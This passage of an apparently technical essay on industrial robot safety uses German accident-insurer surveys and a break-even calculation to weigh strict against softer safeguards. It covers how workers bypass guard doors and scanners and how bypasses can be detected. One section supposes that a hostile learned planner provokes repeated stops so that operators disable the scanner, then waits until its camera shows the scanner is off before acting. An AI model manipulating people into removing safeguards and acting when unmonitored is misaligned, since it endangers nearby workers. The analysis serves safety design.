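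Whether this last rule applies depends on where the learning takes place. Putting a learned planner above an ordinary scanner and rated speed limits doesn't turn those into learned safety functions. A safety critic that served as the safeguard and kept learning after sale would clearly be a learned safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze before sale, because its behaviour no longer evolves. The question doesn't arise for SARA shield, because its checks are fixed calculations and only the planner above them learns.

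## Strict safeguards that are bypassed and softer ones that stay on

Like planners, people who work beside machines bypass safeguards. They usually do it to get on with the job. Some plug a spare actuator into the switch on a guard door so that the machine keeps running with the door open, while others bridge the switch's contacts or unscrew the guard. OSHA attributes a significant number of press injuries each year to safety systems that are unused, bypassed or faulty.

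The strongest argument for softening a safeguard is that operators may disable a strict one. If a safeguard stops the robot fifty times a shift and operators turn it off within days, it no longer limits what the robot can do, while a softer one that they tolerate still provides some protection.

### How often people disable safeguards

Most of the evidence comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now DGUV. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the results of the insurers' 2004 survey, which collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from people on training courses. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* gives figures from an online survey that ran from 2020 to 2022. Nearly 70% of its 839 respondents were safety specialists, reached through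 trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media.

| | 2004 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Mostly metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of safeguards bypassed | Share of machines with a bypass |
| Permanently | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

These figures are opinions, and they varied widely. In 2004 the companies' own safety specialists put the total at 32% and the inspectors at 38%. It's also hard to tell whether bypassing has declined, because the two samples cover different industries and the people in the second one chose to take part. Still, 57% of the newer respondents thought that bypassing had become rarer over ten years. Asking about machines would also normally give a higher figure than asking about individual safeguards, because a machine counts as soon as one of its safeguards is off.

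For the 2004 study, inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire on 202 machines where they found a bypass during a routine visit. This sample shows how people bypass safeguards, but not how common bypassing is, because every machine in it had a bypass. Bypassing took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. When people had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed for automatic production in 69% of cases. Twenty-seven of the machines had already had an accident, though the bypass may not have caused all of them.

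The evidence on robots is much thinner, because only five of the 202 machines in the tables DGUV publishes with the report are robots. Of the 279 disabled devices, 117 were electromechanical switches, four were light barriers, one was a light curtain and none was a laser scanner. That might be reassuring for cells that rely on scanners, or it might mean that few of these machines had one to disable. A scanner also looks normal after somebody has shrunk its protective field on a laptop, and Apfeld and colleagues acknowledge that obvious bypasses may be over-represented compared with those made in software.

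In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said people often or always bypass interlocked guard doors, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats. DGUV notes that the latter devices usually get in the way less.

### Why they do it

About 43% of the reasons that the 2004 respondents gave for bypassing safeguards concerned time. The 68 people who estimated the effect said that clearing a fault would take 59% longer on average without the bypass, although a few answers of 200% or more raise that mean. On 30 to 40% of the machines where people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the task with the safeguard on.

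KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) concludes from the study that designers should pay more attention to users' needs to reduce the incentive to defeat safeguards. Hofmann's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022) likewise attributes most bypassing to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept.

Managers could also forbid bypassing safeguards. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an information sheet with the same main title as the 2006 report, calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat. Respondents put the share of affected machines at 33% in companies where supervisors had tolerated bypassing and at 22.9% where they had not, which is still high. The same person answered both questions, so more observant respondents may have reported both more tolerance and more bypassing.

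None of these surveys measured bypassing before and after a company fitted a softer safeguard. Otto describes the 2006 study as the only systematic investigation of the subject up to then, so the insurers' researchers apparently knew of no such comparison. The nearest substitute is the difference between guard doors and light barriers, but that may instead exist because a door switch is easier to fool. Operators would plausibly leave a softer robot safeguard on, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

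People who build robot cells want softer rules. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* cites a 2025 study of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often, at 45.8%. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents. Integrators have a commercial interest in faster robots, and an effective safety standard can be expected to limit performance to some degree. The result also doesn't show what operators do to the safeguards they have.

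### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that the harm rate is 1 with a working strict safeguard, 5 with a working softer one and 100 with none. If people bypass the softer safeguard 1% of the time, the average harm rate is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. If they bypass the strict one a fraction b of the time, the average is 1 + 99b. Average harm is therefore lower with the softer safeguard if people bypass the strict one more than 5% of the time.

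More generally, if people bypass the softer safeguard for a share s of the time, it wins when

b > (4 + 95s)/99

| Time the softer one is off | Its average harm | The strict one must be off for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 5.95 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 9.75 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 14.50 | 13.6% |

So the softer safeguard has to cut the share of time spent bypassed by about four percentage points. The survey figure of 27% isn't comparable, because it is a share of machines. If someone bypasses a guard door for ten minutes in a 40-hour week, the machine counts as temporarily bypassed, although the safeguard is off for only 0.4% of the time. If a strict safeguard is off for less than 4% of the time, a softer one with a harm rate of 5 can't be safer, even if nobody ever bypasses the softer one. Some cells with laser scanners may well be in this position.

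The answer also depends heavily on the invented rates. People tend to bypass a safeguard when they need to get close to the machine, so the harm rate in those hours may be far higher than for an unguarded machine that nobody approaches. If that rate is 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even for a softer safeguard that is off 1% of the time falls from 5% to 1.4%, which favours softening. If that rate stays at 100 but the harm rate with the softer safeguard on is 20 instead of 5, the break-even rises to 20%, which favours the strict safeguard.

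That last rate is especially hard to estimate for a new planner. When the planner itself has to slow the arm, the rate may be close to 1 if the planner obeys and close to 100 if it doesn't.

### When the planner misbehaves during the bypass

The calculation assumes that misbehaviour is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. This is a poor assumption for planners, though it is reasonable for many equipment faults. A worn position sensor, for example, is about as likely to fail with the guard on as with it off.

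Suppose the same numbers now represent the average harm per act of misbehaviour, and people bypass the strict safeguard 10% of the time and the softer one 1% of the time.

| Share of misbehaviour that falls during a bypass | Strict safeguard | Softer safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the share of time | 10.9 | 5.95 |
| Half | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

If the planner misbehaves at random times, the softer safeguard nearly halves the harm. If half of the misbehaviour happens during a bypass, whichever safeguard is used, the softer one allows slightly more harm than the strict one, even though people bypass it only a tenth as often. If all of the misbehaviour happens during a bypass, the harm is the same with either safeguard.

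Even without hostile intent, a safeguard can be bypassed just when a learned policy is hardest to predict, because the same fault can cause both. In the newer DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards. Suppose a learned policy jams a part, and an operator bypasses the door switch and reaches in to free it. The policy's camera now shows a crooked part and a human hand, which may be unlike anything in its training data, and its next movement is hardest to predict in such a scene.

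A planner can also give operators a growing reason to disable the scanner by repeatedly triggering protective stops, for example by commanding full speed whenever someone stands nearby. The share b in the formula then depends on the planner, so a figure from years with a better-behaved program isn't a reliable estimate. A hostile planner could do this deliberately and then wait until the arm keeps moving with a person in view of its camera, which would show that the scanner was off. Since people often leave a bypass in place for automatic production, the planner might have weeks to choose when to act.

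The severity bound is a maximum, so if its assumptions about people allow for one bypassed minute a year, that minute sets the bound. In the example cell, the bound is contact at 2.0 m/s whether the scanner is off 1% or 30% of the time. A designer can assume that nobody will ever disable the scanner, but the surveys make that assumption hard to defend. Less bypassing still lowers the frequency bound, because it reduces the number of hours in which harm is possible.

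The bound stays at 2.0 m/s only because the monitored speed limit is separate from the scanner. If the monitor always limited the arm to 0.25 m/s, disabling the scanner would expose people to contact at that speed. An operator with a spare actuator can't change this kind of limit, but a technician with access to the safety settings can.

### Detecting the bypass

With either safeguard, the worst-case bound is no lower than with none unless the safety layer detects a bypass and stops the robot. In the newer survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards when asked what would help most. DGUV's two examples are cameras that distinguish people from machines and controls that detect a bypass.

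Suppose a worker has to open a guard door every hour to reload the robot. If the robot has been reloaded twice and the door switch hasn't changed state, somebody has probably disabled the switch. This check is easy to run, but it takes an hour or more to detect the bypass, and a hostile planner controlling the unguarded robot needs only a few seconds to cause harm.

A second sensor can reveal a bypassed door switch much faster. If a scanner inside the cell detects a person while the switch indicates a closed door, the person may have got in past a bypassed switch, and the safety layer can stop the arm at once. As with any other protective stop, the door must be far enough from the arm for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. The bound then assumes that nobody disables both devices, which is a weaker assumption than before but still depends on how people behave.

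Detection makes the safeguard stricter, so on its own it could bring back the original problem. Operators on those machines with no safe way to set up or run the job would still have to do it, so they would look for a way round the detector. They need a permitted alternative, such as moving the arm at no more than 0.25 m/s while holding an enabling switch. In the 2004 study, about 8% of the operators' suggestions were for a new operating mode and about 11% were for a better view of the work.

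### Softening without raising the harm rate

The break-even calculation matters only if the softer safeguard is worse than the strict one when both are working. A softer safeguard may be no worse if it keeps a bound that doesn't depend on the planner. If its harm rate is also 1, any reduction in bypassing is a gain, so there is no break-even point to calculate. The slower arm and smaller protective field behind the 9% productivity gain at two German companies could qualify, provided a safety-rated monitor enforces the speed. A safeguard softened in this way still needs bypass detection, because it gives no protection while it is off.

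It also costs more. Enforced slowing usually takes more floor space than commanded slowing, and designs that track a person's limbs need safety-rated sensors.

Certification may be the larger obstacle for a cell that is already running. In the integrator study, 43.8% of the reported implementation problems concerned the risk assessment, and only 32% of respondents thought it worthwhile to reassess a working cell using recorded data. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) also lists risk assessment as a critical bottleneck. Requirements that are too strict can keep a safeguard from being used at all, as happened when the American press rule required outside validators and none was ever found.

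These burdens fall hardest on small companies, where bypassing also seems to be most common. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines had a bypass, compared with 23.1% in large firms. A small workshop with a light arm may do best with a permanent, monitored speed limit that is low enough for safe contact. The limit slows the robot, but it takes no extra floor space and needs no door switch or scanner that an operator could disable.
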